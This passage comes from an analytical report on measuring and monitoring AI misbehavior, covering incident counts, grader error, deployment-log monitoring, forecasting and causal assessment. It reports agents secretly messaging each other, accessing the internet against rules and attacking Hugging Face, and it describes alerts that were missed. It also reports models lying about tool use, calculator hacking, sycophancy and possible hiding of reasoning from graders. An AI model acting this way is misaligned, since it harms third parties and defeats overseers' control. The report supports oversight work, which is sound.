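| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

Most of the increase came in the last period. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first period, 3.6 a day over the next 88 days, and 10.0 a day in the last period.

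### How strong the statistical evidence is

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared daily incident counts in the first and last periods, each 32 days long. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in one period with every day in the other. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half, and the p-value was around 5 in a trillion. Welch's t-test, which compares the two averages and allows for unequal variances, gave a similarly small p-value.

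Both tests assume the days are independent, which is doubtful. A viral post can prompt others for days, and a new product can affect every day after its release. If all the days in a week moved together, each period would have only about five independent observations, and the smallest p-value a Mann–Whitney test could produce would be 0.008. That would still be significant, but much less extreme.

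A Poisson regression on all 152 days estimated growth of 47 percent a month. Controlling for the daily number of screened posts and negative posts about AI lowered the estimate to about 28 percent. Growth in online discussion may therefore explain a substantial part of the rise, but not all of it. The p-value for the adjusted growth was below one in a billion under the Poisson model and 0.006 under a negative binomial model. Neither model allows one day's count to influence the next.

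It is reasonable to conclude that the number of qualifying incidents on X really did rise. The harder question is why.

### Could the grader have created the rise?

A language model that scores 183,420 posts will make mistakes, so some of the 698 incidents are probably false. But a constant rate of false positives can't explain the increase. If the grader wrongly accepts a fixed share of screened posts, subtracting those errors makes the growth steeper, because they make up a larger part of the first period's small count.

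| Screened posts wrongly accepted | True incidents, first period | True incidents, last period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| 0.05% | 49 | 292 | 5.9 times |
| 0.1% | 34 | 266 | 7.8 times |
| 0.2% | 3 | 212 | about 80 times |

Even if every incident in the first period was false, the same error rate would account for only 111 of the 319 in the last period.

The error rate would have to rise. If it started at 0.1 percent and true incidents grew only as fast as screened posts, it would have to reach about 0.5 percent by March to produce 319. Such a rise is plausible because posts increasingly showed long logs from coding agents, and the grader may misclassify an agent's ordinary errors as disobedience more often than a chatbot's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the grader to classify doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but they also say the boundary between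 following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred.

On 52 posts that two human experts had scored, the grader's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77 on weighted kappa, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. This is a good result, but it doesn't establish how many of the incidents are real.

The sample of 52 posts is too small to measure the grader's error rate precisely enough. Only about one screened post in 200 became an incident, so wrongly accepting half a percent of irrelevant posts could account for the whole total. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and the grader had rejected every one, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.6 percent. The sample also deliberately included examples of each behavior, so it doesn't reflect the mix of posts the grader normally sees.

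The other reason is that weighted kappa gives little weight to small disagreements. A one-point difference on a ten-point scale has 1/81 of the weight of the largest possible difference. But one point can decide whether a post counts as an incident. If the grader had been one point stricter, up to three-quarters of the incidents would not have been counted.

A better check would have experts review all 65 incidents from the first period and a random 100 from the last, without seeing the dates. If they accepted 80 percent of the early incidents and 60 percent of the later ones, the growth would fall from 4.9 times to 3.7 times. Publishing the monthly count of incidents that scored 6 or more would also show whether the rise depends on borderline cases.

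### More agents, better screenshots or a different audience

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people used agents more. Agents with access to files can do damage that a chatbot without it can't, such as deleting a database. During the study, companies released several models designed for longer independent work, and OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents, appeared in November 2025. Several of the study's best-known incidents involved OpenClaw and couldn't have happened before its release.

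The two comparison series don't account for changes in how much people use agents, because they measure how much people talk about AI. Incidents rose by a factor of about 2.9 relative to screened posts. If X users gave agents roughly three times as much work in March as in October, that would explain the remaining growth without any change in how often agents misbehave.

The Observatory may already have the data for a better comparison, because its grader labels posts that describe ordinary AI errors. Agents probably make more of these errors when people use them more. If posts about ordinary agent errors also rose fivefold, the likely explanation would be greater use or more posting by agent users. A much smaller rise would strengthen the case that the agents' behavior changed.

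The count could also rise because users post better evidence. The rubric gives a post without a transcript or screenshot a score of 0, and a post with incomplete evidence is likely to score 4 instead of 5. Clearer screenshots should therefore make scores of 5 grow faster than scores of 4. If both grew at the same rate, clearer evidence is probably not the main cause.

The people posting may also have changed. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the incidents the Observatory recorded in 2026. Developers use agents heavily and know how to capture a log, so an influx of them would raise the count. The Observatory could test this by repeating the analysis with only the accounts that were already posting about AI in October.

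Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between greater use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme. There is fairly good evidence that users are seeing and posting more of this behavior, but much weaker evidence that an agent is more likely to misbehave on a given task.

### The July 2026 surge

The Observatory's next widely reported result was a rise to over 300 incidents in July 2026. An unsigned blog post, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives the figure as 306, an increase of 93.67 percent, which implies 158 in June. It also gives a running total of 1,664 by August.

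The difference between June and July is unlikely to be due to chance. If daily counts vary as much as they did in the earlier study, the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two months is about 1.5 to 2.5.

July was probably not a record, although the OECD's monitor described the rise as a "record surge" and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) referred to a "record pace". The July figure is 9.9 incidents a day, and the Observatory had recorded 10.0 a day in February and March. Eastern Eye gives essentially the same definition of an incident as the earlier study, so the figures should be comparable unless the search terms or the grader changed. If they are, the daily count fell by almost half between March and June and then returned to its earlier level, a pattern that comparing July only with June would miss.

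The surge also overlapped with news of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the incident on July 22, according to Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The attack itself should have added little to the count, because it took place during a test and the earlier study excluded experiments. But the publicity could have caused stimulated reporting.

Daily counts could help separate the two explanations. If incidents were already close to ten a day in early July, OpenAI's announcement can't have caused the rise. If they stayed at June's level of about five a day until July 21, they must have jumped to almost 20 a day for the rest of the month to reach 306. A jump that sudden would suggest publicity, especially if many of the new posts described older events. But a major product release at the same time could have a similar effect.

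Whatever caused the July total to rise, individual cases show that agents sometimes harm other people while carrying out ordinary requests. According to Eastern Eye, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia to get its user a place. The agent later apologized but couldn't restore the stranger's position.

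## Detecting anomalies in deployment logs

Posts on X can show that an agent deleted someone's files, but not how many other agents did similar work without trouble. The company that runs the service has records of both, so it can calculate a rate. Getting from those records to an alarm takes five steps:

1. **Sample.** Having a strong model read every conversation is expensive, so the company draws a random sample. If it samples answers instead of conversations, long conversations count for more.
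2. **Remove identities.** Software strips out names, account details and other identifying information.
3. **Grade.** A grader compares each sampled answer with a written definition of each unwanted behavior. The grader and the definitions have to stay the same throughout.
4. **Aggregate.** The company counts flagged answers by week, model version and product.
5. **Compare.** A CUSUM or another detection rule compares each count with its baseline.

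These steps work for behavior that someone has already defined. Finding behavior nobody thought to define takes other methods, such as clustering.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When a behavior is rare, most flags can be false even if the grader is accurate. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain dangerous medical advice, and a grader catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest. It produces 90 true flags and about 500 false ones, so about 15 percent of the flags are true. The flagged rate is 59 per 100,000 conversations, about six times the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

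In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the grader's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags. In the example, (0.00059 − 0.0005) / (0.9 − 0.0005) gives 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

The correction depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. If f were 0.055 percent, the same flags would imply a true rate of 4.4 per 100,000, and at 0.06 percent the estimate would be negative. To measure f to within 10 percent of its value, people would have to check about 770,000 harmless conversations.

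Having people read some of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they read 200 of the 590 and find that 30 are truly dangerous, the share among all 590 is probably between 10 and 20 percent. That puts the true rate between about 7 and 13 per 100,000, after allowing for the 10 percent of dangerous conversations that the grader misses.

Sensitivity is harder to check. In the example, the ten dangerous conversations the grader misses are among more than 999,000 unflagged ones, so reading a random sample is unlikely to find them. Companies can instead test the grader on conversations already known to be bad, but these may be easier to recognize than new kinds of failure.

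If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the flagged rate would rise by only 15 percent, from 59 to 68, because of the false flags.

### How many conversations a rare behavior needs

The true rate of bad conversations can be above zero even when a sample contains none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. If a company grades 100,000 conversations and finds no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, or 3,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. If the grader catches only half of the bad conversations, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000.

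Detecting a change takes more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test, each period needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. For a doubling from 1.7 to 3.4 per 100,000, that is about 1.4 million conversations per period, which would contain around 24 cases in the first period and 47 in the second. If a long history had already established the baseline exactly, about 580,000 new conversations would be enough.

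For any doubling, the formula simplifies to 23.5/p₁, so detecting a doubling in a behavior that occurs 268 times per 100,000 conversations takes only about 9,000 conversations per period. Grader errors increase the number needed. Detecting a doubling in dangerous medical advice from 10 to 20 per 100,000 would take about 240,000 conversations per period with a perfect grader, but 1.2 million with the false flags in the example.

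One possible shortcut is to make a model misbehave more often in the laboratory, then correct for the inflated rate. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson et al., 2026) tested ways of doing this on a small open model, for behaviors with probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. Telling the model to misbehave took little compute, but the results differed a lot from the bad answers it gives on its own. Training it on real examples worked better, but finding those examples took about a million generated responses. No method closely reproduced the model's natural misbehavior with little compute, so for now there is no good substitute for a large sample.

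### Forecasting a new model's rates

A new model has no history of use to serve as a baseline. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to forecast one. The company took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader checked the model's answers to real users.

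The new model answers messages that users sent to the old one, so a change in what people ask can't affect the forecast. The method holds exposure fixed and measures only the change in harm per unit of exposure.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, although it had revised them after the release. The other comparisons were retrospective. Here are five of the 20 behaviors, as rates per 100,000 answers.

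| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for the first two were good. Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as predicted, which is strong evidence that the model had changed and not just its users. The other three rates were forecast to fall but rose.

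The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, even though the forecast probably rests on only three or four cases. False flags are also unlikely to explain it, because the same grader flagged only 1.7 per 100,000 simulated answers, so its false positive rate on those answers can hardly have been much higher. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulation and the real service, and say they have since fixed the most likely cause.

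In the study's main result, the simulation correctly predicted 92 percent of the time whether the rate of a given kind of disallowed content would rise or fall, counting only kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused bad answers before, was right 54 percent of the time.

Those percentages come from the same 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the older test got seven. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the older test got seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 out of 27 right and the older test got 16. The simulation is probably better, but by less than those percentages suggest.

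The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It did have an advantage on the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer for eight of them.

The forecasts are still a rough baseline for alarms. Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect a doubling would often go off because the forecast was wrong. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This does not show that the forecasts are precise, because some behaviors are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that got their order roughly right would have a high correlation.

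The team also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior. It found none and concluded that no new kind was occurring more often than about 3 times per 100,000 conversations. The rule of three would give a limit of only 0.4 per 100,000 for a sample that size. The team's limit is higher because it allows for an audit that might miss a behavior until it has appeared ten times. The assumption that auditors will notice anything that appears ten times has had little testing. The only new misbehavior the audit has had a chance to find is calculator hacking, which, in retrospect, it would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

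### When the baseline keeps moving

Comparing the new model's first weeks with the old model's last ones, without a forecast, can mislead because rates also change while the model stays the same. For the typical behavior in Williams and colleagues' data, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Only the largest changes tended to come with a new model. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and some from changes in who uses the service and what they ask.

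For example, a company might grade 200,000 conversations a week and find between 40 and 80 cases of some behavior each week, all from the same model. Chance alone would typically move a count of 60 by only about eight, so much of that variation is real. If the old model's last week had 45 cases and the new model's first week has 75, the rise would be significant under a Poisson test, with a p-value below 0.01, even though the old model also had weeks with counts that high.

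A longer history would reveal that, but old data can be misleading, as in disease surveillance. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, then concluded that recent ones might have given better forecasts.

The better solution is to run both models at once and assign users to them at random. A holiday, a news event or a new group of customers then affects both counts equally. But to detect the doubling from 1.7 to 3.4 per 100,000, each model would still need 1.4 million graded conversations, and half the users in the test would have the worse model until it ended.

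### Finding behavior that nobody defined

In 2024, Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without knowing what to look for. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes four steps, all performed by its own model, Claude:

1. Extract attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length.
2. Group conversations with similar themes.
3. Write a title and summary for each group, leaving out private information.
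4. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, so that a rare topic can't expose an individual.

In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader reading them one at a time would have flagged nothing. The accounts were detected because their prompts were so similar. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms before the 2024 US election and when it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

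Some of Anthropic's analysis resembles disproportionality analysis. The company calculated how common each language was across all conversations, then looked for topics in which a language appeared much more often than its overall rate. Someone could do the same with model versions to find topics that produce an unusual share of refusals or complaints after an update.

Anthropic compared Clio's judgments about which groups were concerning with those of its existing safety classifiers and found a correlation of 0.71. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since neither system is known to be right. The disagreements exposed errors in the classifiers, which had missed some harmful translation requests and had flagged job seekers' résumés and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

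As with the clusters in AIID's reports, a company needs an expected size for each of these groups before it can detect an anomaly. If the software forms new groups each month, one topic may be split into two and appear to halve. A company can avoid this by sorting new conversations into the old groups and watching for growth in those that fit none of them.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In a trial that Anthropic (2026) describes, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. The results depended on how the questions were worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

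Questions that presuppose a problem cause the most serious error in anomaly detection. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Claude's group descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst". Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups. Adding a "nothing notable" option to a monitoring question partway through a series will therefore probably make harm appear to fall.

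Another way to find unknown behavior is to give each conversation an **outlier score**. Software converts the conversation into an embedding and measures its distance from its nearest neighbors, perhaps ten of them, in a baseline sample. A large distance means that little in the baseline resembles the conversation. If only 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations exceed the threshold distance, a week with 100,000 conversations should have about 100 outliers, and 160 outliers would be six standard deviations above that.

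But unusual conversations are often harmless, such as the first ones in a language that few users speak. Outlier scores can also miss harmful conversations that resemble many others. The spam accounts' conversations were so similar that, once some were in the baseline, the rest would have had very low outlier scores. Clustering and outlier scores therefore work best together.

### What privacy keeps out of the data

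These methods can only find what is in the sample, and privacy rules leave a lot out. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations and software that connects to the models through the API, which OpenAI sells to programmers. They also excluded coding agents, apart from a separate experiment on employees' use, and, for technical reasons, anything with an attached file. Anthropic's trial left out its business and API customers. Both companies may monitor those customers in other ways, but these published results can't reveal a fault that affects only those customers.

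People may also choose private settings for the conversations that matter most. Suppose the rate of bad answers is 10 per 100,000 in the conversations a company can study and 20 per 100,000 in the rest. If the company can't study 30 percent of conversations, the true rate is 13. If a change in the privacy settings brought all of them into the data, the measured rate would jump from 10 to 13, even though the true rate had not changed.

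Minimum group sizes limit detection in a similar way. A tool that dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations from a sample of 250,000 would hide any behavior rarer than 20 per 100,000. Calculator hacking would have appeared at GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2, but not at GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0.

These limits will probably become stricter. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the trial's results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially. Higher minimums are reasonable for research on how people use Claude, but they would make the data less useful for early warning.

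Removing account details also makes it hard to tell whether 30 bad answers are 30 independent cases or one person asking the same thing 30 times. Keeping a random code for each account solves this without naming anyone, though it makes the data easier to link back to people.

To decide whether a model is being deceptive, OpenAI's graders read its private reasoning as well as its answer. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception would then fall even if models deceived people as often as before.

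### Tests that outsiders can run

Outsiders who can't read a company's logs can send its model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose a way to do this through an API. The tester asks the same question many times in separate sessions, with the same settings, and groups answers that mean the same thing. The shares of the different answers form a distribution, which the tester can compare with an earlier one.

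One simple measure is the **total variation distance**, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose a bank asks a model to assess the same loan application 100 times in March and 100 times in April.

| Answer | March | April | Difference |
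|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Refer to a person | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Reject | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The distance is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.15. The **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is 0.017. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but their values aren't comparable, so a threshold for one can't be used for the other.

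Neither measure shows by itself whether the model changed. Two sets of 100 answers from an unchanged model would differ by about 0.065 on average, because the distance can't be negative and so random differences don't cancel out. A standard test gives the difference between March and April a p-value of 0.09, which is weak evidence of a change. With 300 answers a month and the same shares, the p-value would be 0.0007.

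Because this kind of test repeats the same question, users can't cause a shift in the answers, as they can in logs. The test might therefore detect an unannounced model update or a technical fault, such as those that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. But Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that rare answers may never appear in the sample, and that an outsider can't verify that repeated answers are independent. The test also covers only the questions the tester thought to ask, and API answers may differ from those in a consumer app with its own instructions.

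Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that provides a wider range of questions. The simulation correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. With errors of that size, it can detect a large difference between models but not a doubling.

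### Sycophancy: good scores for a bad update

OpenAI has published accounts of three anomalies in its systems. In the first, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were positive.

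An alarm on user satisfaction would have missed this problem, because such alarms are normally set to trigger when satisfaction falls. The trial also judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained it partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained on such ratings tends to score well on them whether or not its answers are good for people. An independent measure, such as clinicians' ratings of a random sample, would have been a better check.

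OpenAI detected the problem fairly quickly after the release. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release, even when the metrics look good.

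### Goblins: a real rise that looked harmless

The second anomaly was a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin." OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Its use had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 percent.

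OpenAI decided that this wasn't especially alarming. The decision is understandable, because a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and mentioning a goblin in a metaphor is harmless. But the cause remained, and mentions of creatures multiplied with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

This time, staff split the count by product setting. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5 percent of its responses and 66.7 percent of its goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

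(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) = 78

That is the proportional reporting ratio from drug safety, applied to a log. It led investigators to the training for the Nerdy personality, where a reward signal tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning them had then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also picked up the habit.

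The split also shows how a total can hide a spike. Northeastern University (2026), citing OpenAI, reports that goblin mentions in Nerdy responses rose 3,881 percent, or about 40-fold, between December and March. If mentions in other responses had stayed level and the Nerdy share of responses hadn't changed, total goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have less than tripled.

Staff counted goblins because someone had noticed them, but software could compare the frequency of every word before and after an update. With 50,000 words to test, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below one in a million. If "goblin" had appeared in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a rise of 175 percent would easily pass that threshold given a million responses from before the update and a million from after. With only 100,000 from each period, the p-value would be about 0.004, which is far too high. The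 test would also flag new product names and words from news events, so someone would still have to decide which changes mattered.

### Alerts before the Hugging Face attack

The third case was far more serious and took place in OpenAI's research systems rather than in a public product. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI describes warning signs that began two months earlier.

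| Date | What the company saw or did |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began to leave each other messages in an internal system meant for something else |
| Around May 26 | An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
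| July 5 | After heavy agent activity caused an outage, a second alert led staff to find a serious breach of the internal system; they took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed with new restrictions |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A third alert led to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain them |

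The detection rules raised three alarms. Two came before the attack, the first by two weeks. The failures were mostly in the response. Staff treated the June alert as a side effect of a test in which agents were supposed to try hacking. In July they repaired the damage, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the agents' messages meant. The agents then found another way to communicate.

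Monitoring was also slow after the attack, with the third alert coming six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

A simple baseline was enough to detect this, because the expected number of secret messages between agents was zero and even the first one was an anomaly. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use. It also says that the safeguards on its public products, which were switched off for the test, would have recognized the activity as unsafe.

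The warnings look clearer now than they would have at the time, because the table contains only the alerts that turned out to matter. To judge the June 27 decision fairly, we'd need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month and how many were false alarms.

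## Working out what caused a rise

Suppose a customer reports that a coding agent deleted their database, in the same month that such reports triple. Investigators have to work out whether the agent caused this customer's loss, whether a particular change caused the rise in reports, and whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, the agent may well have deleted this database even if the rise came entirely from a news story that prompted people to report old cases.

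### Judging a single case

Drug-safety specialists often have to judge from a short report whether a medicine caused one patient's illness. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sets out six categories for this judgment. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the deleted database.

| Category | Main criteria for a drug | Coding-agent version |
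|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; plausible response when the patient stops the drug; a specific, recognizable event; return on re-exposure, if needed | The log shows the agent's delete command, nobody else had access, and the agent does it again in a copy of the system |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable response to stopping | Deletions stopped when the company switched the agent off, and other causes are unlikely |
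| Possible | Reasonable timing, but something else could explain the event | A scheduled cleanup script was running at the same time |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other plausible explanations | The data vanished two days after the agent's last session, during a disk failure |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The company is still retrieving its logs |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can check | An anonymous post gives no details |

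The **Naranjo scale**, from the University of Toronto, turns similar criteria into points. Its ten questions give a total between −4 and 13. According to *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events*, a score of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Here is how the database case might score with full records, and with only a user's post.

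| Naranjo question | Coding-agent version | Full records | Post only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | Has this agent deleted data before? | 1 | 1 |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Did the loss follow the agent's session? | 2 | 2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | None, since the data stay deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return with the drug? | Does the agent delete a test copy? | 2 | 0 |
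| Could something else explain it? | Could a script or a colleague have done it? | 2 | 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | Does the copy survive with the agent off? | 1 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | None | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | Do wider permissions mean more damage? (not tested) | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way before? | Has this customer had the same loss before? (no) | 0 | 0 |
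| Is there objective evidence? | Do logs confirm the loss? | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9, definite** | **3, possible** |

The points were designed for drugs, so these totals are only an illustration. Timing, recurrence and alternative causes clearly apply to AI incidents too, but blood levels don't.

Recurrence is easier to test for software than for drugs. Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, but an engineer can run the same task in a copy of the system a hundred times without hurting anyone. One clean run proves little, because a model's behavior varies from run to run. By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 60 clean runs to be fairly sure that the agent deletes the database in under 5 percent of runs.

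Causation is harder to establish in the chatbot cases. Suppose a man with severe depression hurts himself after a chatbot encourages him to. Repeating the conversation can show that the chatbot tends to give that reply, but not that the reply caused him to hurt himself. His illness is another possible explanation, and nobody can ethically expose him to the reply again to find out. The causal link in such a case will often rate no higher than "possible", however bad the reply was.

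Structured scales also leave a lot to judgment. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators applied a newer scale to 37 published drug reactions, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.43. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says its categories can reduce disagreement between assessors but can't prove that a drug caused an event.

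### What a report needs to include

Missing information is a problem even in hospitals. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions in children. Four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85 percent of the time.

An AI incident report that names only the product leaves out most of what an investigator needs:

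- **Model version.** A product can change models while keeping its name. Without the version, a failed attempt to reproduce the fault may only mean that the developer has replaced the model.
- **System prompt.** The deployer's instructions may have caused the behavior. Without them, an investigator can't separate the deployer's part from the developer's.
- **Tools and permissions.** An agent that can't delete files can't have deleted the database. The report should list what the agent could do and which actions a person had to approve.

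The full conversation and its exact time also matter because they let the company find the matching log. These details could raise the database case from 3 points to 9.

### Before and after a change

Establishing the cause of one case doesn't explain a rise. The usual method for that is an **interrupted time series**, which compares the counts after a change with a projection of the earlier trend:

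log μ_t = log E_t + β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − t₀)D_t

Here μ_t is the expected count in week t, E_t is exposure, and t₀ is the week of the change. D_t is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is any jump, and β₃ is any change in the trend.

Including the trend prevents the common mistake of attributing existing growth to the update. If complaints grow 4 percent a week throughout, the eight weeks after an update will average 37 percent more complaints than the eight weeks before, even if the update did nothing. In that case, the model would estimate both β₂ and β₃ as zero.

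The method assumes that nothing else affected the count at t₀, which is the assumption that fails most often for AI services. A company may release a model, edit its system prompt and attract bad publicity in the same week. D_t is then the same for all three, so no amount of weekly data can separate their effects. The July 2026 surge in loss-of-control reports has this problem because it overlapped with news of the Hugging Face attack.

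**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group that didn't get the change. Suppose an update goes only to a chatbot's Android users. Their complaints rise from 30 to 60 per 100,000 conversations, while iPhone users' complaints rise from 20 to 30. The Android rate doubled, but the iPhone rate rose by half without the update. Dividing 2 by 1.5 gives about 1.33, which suggests that the update raised complaints by a third.

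Subtracting the iPhone rise of 10 complaints from the Android rise of 30 leaves 20 attributable to the update. The ratio method leaves only 15, because it implies that Android complaints would have reached 45 without the update. The ratio is more suitable if publicity caused the shared rise, because publicity multiplies the probability that a user reports a problem. Both methods assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A news story specifically about the Android app would break that assumption.

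If every user got the update, a comparison series can replace the missing group of users without it. For example, an equally large rise in billing complaints would suggest that people were using the service more or had become more willing to complain, but a fault that affected both kinds of complaint could also explain it.

### Giving the change to 10 percent of users

A **staged rollout** releases a change to some users before the rest. Choosing those users at random makes the two groups comparable.

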